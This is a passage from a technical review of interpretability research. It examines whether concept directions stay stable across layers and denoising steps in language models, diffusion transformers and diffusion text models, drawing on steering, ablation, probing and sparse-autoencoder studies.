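For example, Billa tried to steer Gemma 2 2B from London towards Paris. With steering at layer 22, where the lens could read some of the answers, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering had no effect at layer 13, where the lens could read none of them.

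The correlation is high partly because many families had a lens accuracy near zero and could not be steered at all. Among families with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, but stayed at 0.84 or higher in three other models. Lens accuracy and steering effects also both increase with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after controlling for depth across the five original kinds of prompt.

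Choosing the layer with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.7 per cent of the best possible effect for four of those five kinds of prompt. For geography, lens accuracy was highest at layer 25, but the best layer was 22, and using layer 25 gave only 0.1 per cent of the best possible effect.

According to Billa, steering works when the unembedding maps the added vector to the target word. This explanation leaves out the layers between the one where the vector is added and the output. On the translation view, those layers should convert an earlier layer's vector into one that the unembedding can map to the word. In this experiment they mostly did not, even though a trained probe could detect the concept. The difference of means at the earlier layers may not be what the model converts, or the steering may have been too weak.

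In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern with a different kind of vector. The study tested six models on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or plural. Each vector was the mean activation after 15 worked examples minus the mean activation without any. These vectors steered best at layers 2 to 8, but the logit lens could not decode the correct answers until layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, steering worked even though lens accuracy did not exceed 10 per cent at any layer.

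The two results can be reconciled because the latest layer at which a vector works depends on what it represents. Each of Billa's vectors represents one answer, such as "Paris", which the unembedding can decode directly. Nadaf's vectors represent tasks, so the remaining layers still have to work out the answer for each input. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to the task vectors, the resulting words made no sense, even for vectors that produced the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

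Nadaf also checked whether the lens failed because earlier layers use a different format. A simplified tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 gaps between steering and reading. However, its translators could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately. They could not mix coordinates, as a rotation does, so the check does not rule out that the formats differ by a rotation.

### Removing the direction

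A direction borrowed from another layer must match the local direction much more closely to ablate a concept than to read it. Suppose the borrowed direction has a cosine of c with the difference of means at the new layer. Projecting activations onto it separates the two groups' means by c times the full distance between them. Ablating it leaves the means separated by √(1 − c²) times that distance.

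| Cosine with the local direction | Share of the gap that a borrowed probe sees | Reduction in the gap after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.285 | 29% | 4% |

At Henry's average entry-exit cosine of 0.285, a borrowed direction would be almost useless for ablation, though it might still serve as a probe.

This matters for Henry's ablation results because in most of these tests the direction came from the last layer of a zone and was ablated one layer later, unless the zone ended at the network's last layer. At the end of the network, ablating concept directions had reduced the separation between the groups by an average of 66.3 per cent, compared with 0.07 per cent for random directions. In every pairing, the concept direction reduced the separation more than any of the ten random ones did.

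The average leaves out 21 pairings in which ablation did not reduce the separation, most of them involving GPT-2 or GPT-2 medium. In the main test on GPT-2, ablation increased the separation for 12 of 17 concepts. Random directions are also expected to have a tiny effect in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so the ratio between 66.3 and 0.07 is weak evidence of the concept direction's strength.

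No single layer accounted for the whole effect. In 42 cases from three models where a concept had several zones, Henry removed the direction after every possible combination of zones. The deepest zone was the most effective single site in 40 cases, but removing the direction there still left some of the separation. It may have been most effective simply because it was close to the layer where Henry took the measurement, which left the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

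Removing the direction at all the sites together worked better than removing it at the best single site in 13 of 16 cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but never in Pythia 6.9B or GPT-2 XL. The failures may occur because ablating the direction at an early layer changes the later activations, so a direction estimated from the unaltered model no longer fits them.

Ablating only at the earlier sites also reduced the separation after the deepest zone in 37 of the 42 cases. The average reduction was 15 to 40 per cent, depending on the model. The later representation therefore depended partly on the earlier direction, perhaps because the old component remained in the stream or because later layers converted it into a new one. The result is harder to explain if each zone computes the concept entirely from scratch. Henry does not draw a causal conclusion from this result.

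### Why successful transfer does not prove a shared direction

A vector found at one layer can work at another because it overlaps slightly with that layer's own direction for the concept. If the two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.4, multiplying the first by 2.5 gives it the same component along the local direction as the layer's own vector. The rest of the vector may do little harm. A study that tries many strengths and reports the best can therefore find successful transfer between directions that are 66 degrees apart.

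Very different vectors can also produce the same behaviour. Nadaf cites an experiment in which more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors had the same effect. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a vector built from one set of reasoning problems also worked on a general-knowledge test, although it did not align with the vector built from that test. Similarity was not sufficient for steering to work either, since vectors from different datasets in a Qwen model had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but no effect on behaviour.

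The same improvement in a score can come from different mechanisms. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained in the Qwen model mainly made the answer begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the prompt, without any steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement in maths scores. Vectors at earlier layers also raised these scores, but by changing the model's later computations.

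Finally, a model's response to an added vector doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, because later layers may react to a vector that ordinary inputs never produce at the layer where it was added.

### A full layer-by-layer test

A decisive experiment would test every source layer m against every destination layer n, for many concepts. In a 32-layer model, this gives 1,024 pairs per concept. The experimenter would estimate the source and destination vectors from separate halves of the examples, so that the pairs with m = n show how well transfer can work when the vectors differ only by sampling error.

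To match the strength across layers, the experimenter would replace h(n) with

h(n) + α r(n) v̂,

where v̂ again has length 1, r(n) is the median length of activations at layer n, and α sets the relative strength. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) describes this scaling in a speech model. Its code also multiplies the push by 1 − l/31 at layer l, which makes it weaker with depth, so a transfer test should leave that factor out. It should also use several values of α, because two vectors may need different strengths to work equally well.

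Each pair of layers needs at least five versions of the test:

- the borrowed vector from layer m
- layer n's own vector
- the borrowed vector after translation from m to n
- random vectors of the same length
- the borrowed vector after a translation fitted on shuffled pairs of concepts.

Murphy and Brostow used similar controls when transferring vectors between models. To translate a direction from an earlier layer to a later one, an experimenter could use the model's derivatives or a map fitted on other concepts. *FishBack* (2026) gives some reason to expect derivatives to help. Its method chooses steering directions by how strongly they affect the model's predictions. At all ten layers tested, across three models, carrying this measure back from the output through the derivatives caused less unintended change than using it unaltered, though the difference was not statistically significant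 in Llama 3 8B.

The result for each pair could be the ratio

(borrowed effect − random effect) / (local effect − random effect).

A ratio near 1 means that the borrowed vector works as well as the local one. If even the local vector has almost no effect, the denominator is close to zero, and the pair should be left blank rather than counted as a failed transfer. High ratios without translation would suggest that the direction stays the same across layers. If the ratio were high only after translation, the direction would more likely change between layers in a way the map captures. If the vector failed with and without translation where the local one worked, the later layers would probably be computing the concept differently, or the map would be wrong.

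The experimenter should also compare side effects on unrelated words, since two vectors may produce the same target behaviour through different mechanisms. Ablating the borrowed and local directions would test whether the model relies on either when it is not being steered.

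## Whether the findings carry over to diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer has the same kind of residual stream as a language model, so there is reason to expect its concept directions to behave similarly. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, give the update for one part of a layer in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. Leaving out normalization, it is

h_after = h_before + gate ⊙ MLP(h_before),

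where MLP is the layer's multilayer perceptron, gate is a list with one number for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The gate depends only on the denoising step and a summary of the prompt. For a given prompt and step, the activation at any depth is therefore still the sum of everything the layers have added. An early component survives unless later layers cancel it, as in a language model.

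### What differs from a language model

Experiments on language models often measure a concept at a single token, but a visual concept spreads over many patches. FLUX uses 1,024 patches for a 512 by 512 pixel image. Averaging over patches gives a single vector, but it can make a concept's direction appear to rotate between layers. Suppose making a scene happier shifts face patches by one unit along direction A and background patches by one unit along a perpendicular direction B. At one layer, 30 per cent of patches have shifted along A and 10 per cent along B, and at a later layer the shares are reversed. The averaged differences are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), with a cosine of 0.6, although A and B are the same at both layers.

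The gates can also turn a direction. If the perceptron computes (1, 1), a gate of (1, 1) leaves it unchanged, but a gate of (1, 0.2) turns it by 34 degrees. The same perceptron output can therefore enter the stream in different directions at different denoising steps.

Language models and diffusion transformers also differ in how text enters. In PixArt-α, a text-to-image model, every block (the usual name for a layer in these models) receives the same prompt vectors through cross-attention. Each block can therefore use its own weights to add the concept to the image tokens, regardless of what earlier blocks added. FLUX's first 19 blocks keep separate text and image streams linked by joint attention, and the remaining 38 process text and image tokens together.

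Finally, a diffusion transformer outputs an estimate of the noise, the clean image or a combination of the two, using a linear layer that produces a few numbers for each patch. If it produces 16 numbers and the stream has 1,000 dimensions, the layer can respond to at most 16 independent directions. Ignoring normalization, a change along the other 984 just before this layer would have no effect. A language model's unembedding matrix can respond to every direction in the stream because it has tens of thousands of rows.

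A concept direction near the end of a diffusion transformer could therefore be easy to read but useless for steering. The limit is looser in models that work directly on pixels, because a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 numbers. In either case, no row of the final matrix stands for a word such as "happy", so the argument that a linear readout forces linear representations would apply to the numbers that make up the image rather than to a concept such as happiness.

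### Concept vectors in PixArt

In a 2026 experiment, researchers applied the difference of means to PixArt-α. For each concept, they wrote 35 pairs of prompts, such as "a happy person in a park" and "a sad person in a park". They recorded the cross-attention output at every block and each of 20 denoising steps, averaged it over the patches, and subtracted one group's mean from the other's. This gave a separate vector for each block and step.

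To steer the model, the researchers added each vector to the cross-attention output at its own block. The vectors varied substantially in length between blocks. The researchers divided all the vectors at a given step by the same number, so that one strength setting could control every block while the longer vectors kept their greater influence.

Facial expressions and artistic styles intensified smoothly as the steering strength increased. Steering often matched or exceeded a direct prompt on CLIP similarity, an automatic score of how well an image fits a description. A vector for surprise, built only from prompts about people, also worked on a cat and combined well with a vector for watercolour. Steering behaved similarly in PixArt-Σ, a related model.

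Part of the effect comes from the way these models use prompts. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler combines them as

without + w(with − without).

The researchers steered only the prediction made with the prompt. This formula multiplies any change in that prediction by w, which they set to 4.5. Steering strengths are therefore hard to compare with those in language models, which usually don't use this formula.

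Adding a concept worked more reliably than subtracting one. The researchers suggest this is because the prompt keeps reinforcing the concept the vector is meant to remove. Subtracting one concept vector from another was also much less stable than adding them, so the researchers describe the representation as only approximately linear.

They also tried principal components, and using the first two together gave visibly better results than using the first alone. They take this as a hint that some concepts occupy a small subspace. But they computed the components from all the activations, which also vary between scenes. If the first component partly reflects the scene, the difference of means could be split between the first two components. Two components would then work better than one even for a concept with a single direction.

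With only 35 prompt pairs, sampling error could affect the estimated directions. The researchers tracked how quickly each estimate approached the final one as they added pairs, but the final estimate includes all the earlier pairs. Even if the data were pure noise, the mean of the first 30 pairs would have an expected cosine of about 0.93 with the mean of all 35. Comparing estimates from separate halves of the pairs, as Henry did for language models, would be a stricter check.

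### What a cross-attention vector measures

The cross-attention output is what one part of a block adds to the stream. In the additive equation for the difference of means, it therefore belongs to u(l), the contribution of layer l, rather than to δ(l), the accumulated difference. The directions of u(l) and δ(l) can behave very differently.

The concept direction in the stream can turn slowly even when the cross-attention vectors at different blocks have low similarity. For example, if each block adds a concept vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the vectors at any two blocks have a cosine of 0. The accumulated difference δ has length 3 after nine blocks and √10 after ten, so the cosine between δ at those two points is 0.95. High similarity between the cross-attention vectors would not show that the direction persists either, because self-attention and the perceptron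 also write to the stream.

*CASteer* (2025) uses a similar method to remove concepts, again with one cross-attention vector for each layer and step. It finds that 50 prompt pairs are enough. To test whether the vectors contain a recognizable concept, it gives the model the uninformative prompt "X" and replaces all the cross-attention outputs with the concept's vectors, which leaves them as the image's only source of prompt information. Because the test uses the full set of layer-specific vectors, it doesn't show whether one of them could replace the others.

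Vectors fitted by training can also be specific to a layer. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fits separate vectors for different block outputs, text and image streams, and ranges of denoising steps, with 288,768 numbers in total. The vectors depend on depth but not on the prompt or on particular image patches. Every token in a stream receives the same vector, so vectors fitted at one image resolution can be used at another without adjustment.

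### Reading concepts in music and images

*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* describes linear probes for instruments, vocals and genre in Stable Audio Open, a diffusion transformer that generates audio. The probes recovered strong concept directions from the intermediate activations, and their weights served as steering vectors. Steering was strongest at early layers and worked across many different prompts.

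The more strongly the researchers steered, the more of the concept their probes detected. This measure is partly circular because probes also supplied the directions. Using a separate model that interprets audio, the researchers confirmed that steering could suppress concepts, but they found evidence of added concepts only in some settings. Adding concepts was more reliable than suppressing them in PixArt but not here, so diffusion transformers as a class do not seem to favour addition.

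The advantage of steering at early layers does not show that later layers share the early layers' directions. An intervention at an early layer passes through more of the network, so more layers can help turn it into a coherent change in the music. Nadaf's task vectors for language models also worked best at early layers.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) locates concepts in images made by FLUX. The user supplies words such as "cat" and "sky", and each word gets its own vector. At every layer, the text stream's existing weights update this vector using information from the image. The image patches do not attend to these vectors, so adding the words does not change the picture.

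The method then takes the dot product between the word's attention output and that of each patch. A high value marks a patch where the concept is present. Averaging these values over 18 layers gives a map of where the concept appears. On a benchmark of 4,276 images, these maps outperformed at least 11 other methods, and were sharper than maps made from the model's ordinary cross-attention weights.

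The dot product is meaningful even though FLUX's text and image streams have separate coordinates, because it compares attention outputs. Each output, whether for the word or for an image patch, is a weighted sum of the same set of value vectors, which are the vectors that attention copies between tokens. The outputs therefore share coordinates until separate matrices map them back to the two streams.

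*ConceptAttention* provides good evidence that concepts are linearly readable at many depths, but it does not use a fixed direction. The model's own text weights update the word's vector at every layer, much as the translation view would require. Comparing these maps with maps from a vector frozen at one layer would show how much the updates matter.

### Where concepts enter the image

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks through which prompts bring particular concepts into an image. For each block, they measured the length of the vector that the concept's words add to each image token through attention. They then ranked the blocks by the average length over tokens, prompts and random starting points.

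They then generated images again while hiding the concept from the highest-ranked blocks. For example, when the full prompt was "the Batman walking through a desert", those blocks received "a character walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, doing this at four blocks reduced the number of artists with a recognizable style from 156 to 32. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12.

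The pattern depended on the model and the concept. SANA, another text-to-image model, concentrated concepts in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, hiding the concept from the top blocks affected copyrighted characters, places and celebrities more than animals.

These results identify where concepts enter, but the ranking uses only the length of each contribution, not its direction. Van Gogh's style could enter through 12 blocks along one shared direction or along 12 different ones. If the directions differ, the accumulated direction should turn most sharply at the blocks that Zarei and colleagues identified. An experimenter could check this by computing the difference of means in the stream before and after each block.

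Mazur and colleagues traced how features at different depths connect. They trained transcoders, networks that predict a perceptron's output from its input as a sum of a few learned directions. They used a separate transcoder for each block and stream of FLUX, so a feature at one block has no assigned counterpart at another. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

z · ((g ⊙ gate) · d),

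where z is the strength of the earlier feature, d is the direction it writes, and g is the gradient of the later feature's input with respect to the stream just after the earlier block. This gradient carries the later feature's reading direction back through the blocks between them, like the transpose rule for probes. It holds the attention weights and the intervening perceptrons' outputs fixed for one prompt and one denoising step. A path through another perceptron appears as a separate step in the graph of connections.

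A large contribution can connect two directions that have a low cosine similarity, even if they are in different streams, such as a direction for a word in the prompt and one for a feature of the image. The method therefore measures the kind of connection that the translation view proposes, but it does not show whether a later feature represents the same concept as an earlier one or something computed from it.

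Mazur and colleagues tested some of these connections by strengthening or suppressing features during generation, then having people judge the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the model's colour biases more often than changing the target feature alone, when the overall size of the intervention was the same. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they tended to be active together.

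This suggests that controlling a visual concept can require several directions at different depths. However, the case studies came from an exploratory search in which the researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, keeping those that suggested a testable hypothesis. The results show that such pathways exist, but not how common they are.

### What happens near the output

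Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-Space Diffusion*, studied the layers of several diffusion transformers that generate images from a category label. They measured the effective number of dimensions in which the patches of an image differ:

R = 1 / Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along the i-th principal direction. Ten equally important directions give R = 10. If one direction accounts for 90 per cent of the variation and nine others share the rest equally, R is about 1.2.

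Noise also raises R because it spreads variation over many directions. The researchers therefore measured how much the activations changed when they replaced the noise but kept the image, and how much they changed when they replaced the image but kept the noise. The "noise fraction" is the first change divided by the sum of the two. Together, the measures suggested three stages, with the shallow layers behaving differently for noisy and nearly clean inputs:

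| Stage | Where it occurs | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Shallow layers, noisy input | The noise fraction falls with depth |
| Local feature expansion | Shallow layers, nearly clean input | R rises and the noise fraction stays low |
| Basis lift-up | Deep layers | R rises sharply and the noise fraction is very low |
| Posterior projection | Final linear layer | R falls to match the model's target |

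Ning and colleagues found this pattern in models that work on pixels and models that work on compressed images. They explain the lift-up as preparation for the final layer. That layer can make only a linear prediction, so the earlier layers spread the relevant information over many directions. In support of this, linear probes could recover the clean image from the first layers of the lift-up.

If the deep layers add many new directions, a concept's direction may rotate there even after the concept has become readable. But the researchers subtracted the average patch from every patch before calculating R. A concept vector averaged over patches is a difference between average patches, so the subtraction removes what that vector describes. The variation among patches could therefore expand into many dimensions while the averaged concept direction stayed fixed.

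The final linear layer keeps only the directions it needs for its prediction, so steering along a direction that is readable in the last block may not affect the image. Testing vectors from a range of earlier blocks would show where steering starts to lose its effect.

*Structured Residual Connectivity Matters for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) offers indirect evidence about the outer layers. It pairs each layer in the first half of DiT-XL/2, a 28-layer image model, with the layer equally far from the end, and compares their gradients. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase a chosen measure of the output. The outer pairs had more similar gradients than most pairs further in, except those close to the centre, where the paired layers are neighbours.

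The paper links early and late layers to fine visual detail and middle layers to meaning. If that is right, a direction for texture and a direction for an object might persist across different parts of the network. But the paper's gradients were computed from a single measure, the squared size of the output, at one noise level and on four random inputs. They are not concept directions, and the paper attributes the agreement between early and late layers to pathways that coordinate them.

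### Moving a direction between text and images

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested whether a vector built from text can steer image generation, and vice versa. Their three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, generate images one token at a time, using the same weights they use for text, and none is a diffusion model. The results therefore concern visual concepts in models that work much like language models.

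For each of eight concepts, the researchers built one vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images, such as a happier and a sadder version of the same person. They averaged the image activations over all image tokens. They then tested how well the sentence vector steered images compared with the image vector, and how well the image vector steered text compared with the sentence vector.

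In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had 84 per cent of the image vectors' effect on images, and image vectors had 74 per cent of the text vectors' effect on text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak image vectors.

Transfer did not require similar directions. The cosine between a concept's text and image vectors reached 0.60 in UniAR and 0.51 in Liquid. In Emu3.5 it was near zero for every concept except colour, but the text vectors could still steer images. Across all three models, higher cosines were only moderately associated with better transfer (rank correlation 0.38). The researchers chose the range of steering strengths separately for each kind of transfer, which can hide a small overlap between directions.

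Text and image activations occupied separate regions even where their concept vectors were similar. In UniAR's middle layers, the mean activation for happy images was over ten times closer to the mean for sad images than to the mean for happy sentences, but the happy-sad vectors from text and images had a cosine of 0.47. Two layers of a diffusion transformer could likewise have very different activations but similar concept directions, so comparing whole activations would be a poor test of whether the directions persist.

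Zeng and colleagues applied each vector at the layer it came from, so they compared text with images, not one layer with another. Text vectors steered images best in the middle layers of all three models, while image vectors steered text best in early layers of UniAR and late layers of the other two.

### Diffusion language models

The experiments on image and music models show that concepts can often be read linearly and that adding directions can change the output. Far fewer studies have compared the same concept's direction at different depths. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) does so in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models that generate text.

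These models start with a row of masked tokens and fill in some at each step. Unlike image models, they receive no step number. Rulli and colleagues looked for an internal signal of progress, defined as the share of tokens already filled in. They divided progress into 100 levels and averaged the activations for each level at every layer. They then subtracted each layer's overall mean and computed the cosine between vectors for the same level at different layers.

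| | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 28 |
| Agreement across depth | Strong between most layers, weaker with distance | Strong within layers 1–6, 7–20 and 21–27, weak between these blocks |
| Last layer | Nearly perpendicular to the others | Nearly perpendicular to the others |
| Layer used for the main steering test | 29 | 25 |

The same kind of signal can therefore keep roughly the same direction through most of one model but change direction between stages in another. Dream's blocks resemble the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed for ordinary language models. The last layer is a poor place to look for a shared direction in either model.

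Rulli and colleagues also plotted the 100 vectors on each layer's own first two principal components. After rescaling, the points traced a similar arch at every layer in both models. This is compatible with a translation between Dream's three blocks, but it is weak evidence for one because a smoothly ordered series of vectors often forms an arch in such a plot. Since each layer has its own axes, the similar shape also does not show whether the axes point the same way across layers.

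The direction also depended on where within a layer the researchers measured it. The progress vectors at the outputs of self-attention and the perceptron pointed in nearly opposite directions. Measuring only one of these outputs could misrepresent the stream that receives both. The same problem could affect the cross-attention vectors from PixArt.

Linear probes could predict progress from individual tokens in the early and middle layers, but in the final layers they did no better than guessing the average. Non-linear probes remained much more accurate across most of the later layers. Steering, however, had its strongest effects near the end of the network. The researchers steered by subtracting the mean vector for the current level of progress and adding the one for another level. At layer 29 of LLaDA, steering towards completion made the model more confident in its predictions, and steering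 towards an earlier stage made it less confident. Random vectors of the same length had no consistent effect on confidence.

LLaDA's directions were similar across most of its depth, but in shallow layers, steering with the progress vectors had about as little effect as steering with random ones. Rulli and colleagues changed the signal at layer 6 and tracked it with non-linear probes. For most targets, the probe readings had almost returned to normal by the final layers. Similarity between directions therefore did not mean that a vector had the same causal effect at every depth.

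This is probably because later layers can recompute progress from the masked tokens, which remain after an experimenter alters the signal. The prompt may play a similar role in PixArt. Every block receives the prompt, so later blocks can restore a concept that an experimenter subtracted at an earlier block.

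## Whether a direction holds as the noise level changes during generation

Diffusion models learn from images mixed with random noise. A common recipe is

x(t) = √a · x(0) + √(1 − a) · noise,

where x(0) is the clean image, usually in compressed form, and a depends on the step t. Each coordinate of the noise is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The input is almost clean when a is near 1 and almost pure noise when a is near 0. Flow models such as FLUX weight the image and the noise differently, but the argument is the same.

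### What noise does to the input

The noise has the same distribution whether or not an image contains the concept, so it cancels in the difference of means. If that difference is δ for clean images, it is √a · δ for noisy ones. Adding noise therefore shrinks the difference in the input without changing its direction. The linear layer that converts image patches into tokens preserves this property. Any rotation must come from later in the network, either from its non-linear computations or from the scales and shifts that depend on the step number.

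Noise makes the direction harder to read and estimate. Suppose the means of clean images with and without a concept are 4 apart, in units where the noise has standard deviation 1 before scaling, and ignore variation within each group. At a = 0.9, the means are 3.8 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so they are 12 noise standard deviations apart.

| a | Separation in noise deviations | Best accuracy with one threshold | Expected cosine between two estimates |
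|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | Nearly 100% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 98% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 75% | 0.05 |

The last column applies the earlier formula for sampling error, with 250 examples per group, 4,096 dimensions and fresh noise for every example. The true direction is the same in every row, but at a = 0.1 two estimates would look almost unrelated. Experimenters can avoid most of this error by giving both members of a pair the same noise, which cancels in the subtraction, at least in the input.

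The source of the difference between two runs also changes during generation. At the first step, runs with different prompts but the same random seed start from the same pure noise, so their image tokens are identical and any difference comes from the prompt. At later steps the image tokens also differ, because each prompt has already influenced the picture.

### One vector for every step

Early evidence for stable directions came from U-Nets, an older design that shrinks an image in stages to a small central layer, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it. In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh found directions in the bottleneck that edited the generated image and worked across denoising steps.

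Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, tested a similar idea in FLUX.1, mainly to remove unwanted concepts from images. They wrote pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", using 20 pairs for an object or style and 135 for nudity. They ran both prompts in a pair with the same seed, recorded the text stream after each of the 19 blocks that keep text and image separate, and took the difference of means. This gave one vector per block for each of 512 token positions, and they scaled each vector to length 1.

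To remove a concept during image generation, they subtracted these vectors from the text stream and then restored each token vector's original length. They also steered a prompt summary vector, which helps set the scales and shifts in every block. The block vectors describe the accumulated stream, δ(l), unlike the cross-attention vectors from PixArt.

The PixArt experiment used a separate vector for each step. Konovalova and colleagues asked whether the vectors from the first step would do for all of them. They tested this by removing the cartoon dog Snoopy from images made by FLUX.1 schnell, a distilled version that needs only four steps. Lower CLIP scores mean that the images look less like Snoopy:

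| Steps steered | Vectors | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.0 |
| All four | From the first step | 18.7 |
| All four | Separate for each step | 18.7 |
| First two | From the first step | 18.8 |
| Last two | From the first step | 26.5 |

The first-step vectors did as well as the separate ones. They also worked in FLUX.1 dev, the full model, over 28 steps. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 605 exposed body parts without steering and 152 with it. However, the comparison between shared and separate vectors covered only Snoopy and the four-step model.

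Vectors from the distilled model worked almost as well in the full one, leaving 156 detections. The nudity directions computed separately in the two models had an average cosine of 0.71 across the 19 blocks, which shows that distillation left the direction largely intact. Both sets of vectors came from the first step, where the image input is pure noise, so this result is not evidence that the direction is stable across noise levels.

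Each block had its own vectors throughout, so the experiment tested whether vectors could be shared across steps, but not across layers. Steering only the first third of the blocks lowered the Snoopy score to 21.7, while steering only the last third left it at 26.2. Intervening in the late blocks had little effect even with vectors made for them.

### Why the text stream is an easy case

Concept directions are more likely to be stable in the text stream than in the image stream. The prompt stays the same throughout generation, so the text stream starts each step from the same vectors. Noise enters through the image tokens and reaches the text tokens only through joint attention, though the scales and shifts can also change the text stream from step to step. In the image stream, the input changes at each step as a picture emerges from the noise.

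The direction changed between steps even in the text stream. Konovalova and colleagues computed the cosine between each block's first-step direction and its direction at later steps. For every concept, the cosine was highest at the second step and lowest at the third or fourth. At the second step, the lowest value for any concept and block was 0.26. That is far above chance for random vectors but barely above 0.25, the average cosine they found between nudity and a different concept when comparing the two versions of FLUX.

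The shared vectors therefore worked even though the direction changed, probably because the steps with the most different directions hardly matter for steering. Mazur and colleagues' tracing method attributes 89.9 per cent of the influence on schnell's output to text-stream features at the first step, but only 5.4 per cent at the fourth. Steering the last two steps gave a Snoopy score of 26.5, the same as steering only the prompt summary and none of the blocks.

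That result alone could mean that the first-step vectors were wrong for the later steps. But steering all four steps with each step's own vectors was only 0.1 points better than steering just the first two. Steering the early steps had already removed most of Snoopy, so better vectors for the later steps might have had little left to remove. A cleaner test would be to steer only the last two steps, once with the first-step vectors and once with their own.

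The concept also became harder to read from the text stream as generation proceeded. The researchers trained a new linear classifier at each block and step, using text activations averaged over tokens. The average score was 0.95 at the first step, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and fell at later steps. Classifiers that read image features usually improve as generation proceeds, at least until the image is nearly clean.

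### Layout first, texture last

Experiments that edit the image features directly provide evidence of change. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion v1.4, each with 5,120 features. The model is a U-Net that takes in the prompt through attention. They labelled each feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active.

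These labels let the researchers predict where objects would appear in the finished image. At the first step, before the model's output showed anything recognizable, the predicted and actual regions already overlapped with a score of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions improved until about the middle of generation and then levelled off.

Tinaz and colleagues then edited features in the bottleneck. In one test, they tried to confine each of ten kinds of object to a chosen quarter of the picture. In another, they strengthened features for a cartoon look, beach scenery or painting, and counted an edit as successful if the image became more similar to the feature's labels.

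| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average gain in CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

Chance for the first test is 25 per cent. Early style edits mostly changed the image's composition without giving it the intended style, while late edits changed only fine texture. The late stage was also half as long as either of the other two, so late edits had fewer steps to take effect.

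Steering the same kind of concept therefore has different effects at different noise levels, but this does not show that the concept's direction rotates. Once the layout is fixed, steering with even the correct direction for "dog" may not move the dog. Steering in the late layers of a language model has the same timing problem. The researchers also used different steering strengths at each stage.

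Their features also can't show whether a direction rotates between stages, because each stage has its own autoencoder. For the style edits, the researchers matched features across stages by how similar their word labels were and did not compare their directions.

The labels suggest one reason why directions might turn. In one example, the features for "church" covered the whole building in the middle of generation but left out its doors and windows at the end. The model apparently assigned those parts to more specific concepts. If the patches on a door first shift along a general building direction and later along a door direction, the average difference between images with and without a church will change too.

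Tinaz and colleagues expect similar behaviour in diffusion transformers because they think the training objective shapes the concepts more than the architecture does. They also note that U-Nets have skip connections, which carry information around the bottleneck and may weaken an edit made there. Repeating the experiment in a transformer would avoid this problem.

### One dictionary for all noise levels

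A single sparse autoencoder trained on activations from many noise levels makes features comparable, since each feature keeps the same direction in the dictionary. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, trained such autoencoders for the 28 layers of PixArt. They compared a plain version with one that first adjusts each activation according to the step:

h′ = h · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t).

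A small network computes the scale and shift for each coordinate, starting from the values PixArt uses. The shift cancels in the difference of means, but the scale, like the gates in FLUX, can turn a direction. The adjustment is therefore a restricted translation map between noise levels that can rescale coordinates but cannot mix them.

This adjustment should help a lot if directions change greatly with the noise level in a way that rescaling can undo. On new images, it raised the average cosine between the original and reconstructed activations from 0.935 to 0.944. When the researchers trained on a random sixteenth of the tokens, the gain was even smaller, from 0.962 to 0.964. The squared error fell by 17 to 19 per cent in the two comparisons.

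The small gain in cosine is weak evidence that directions hold across noise levels. A dictionary of 73,728 features could contain separate features for the same concept at high and low noise. The cosine also compares whole activations, and a component common to all images can dominate them.

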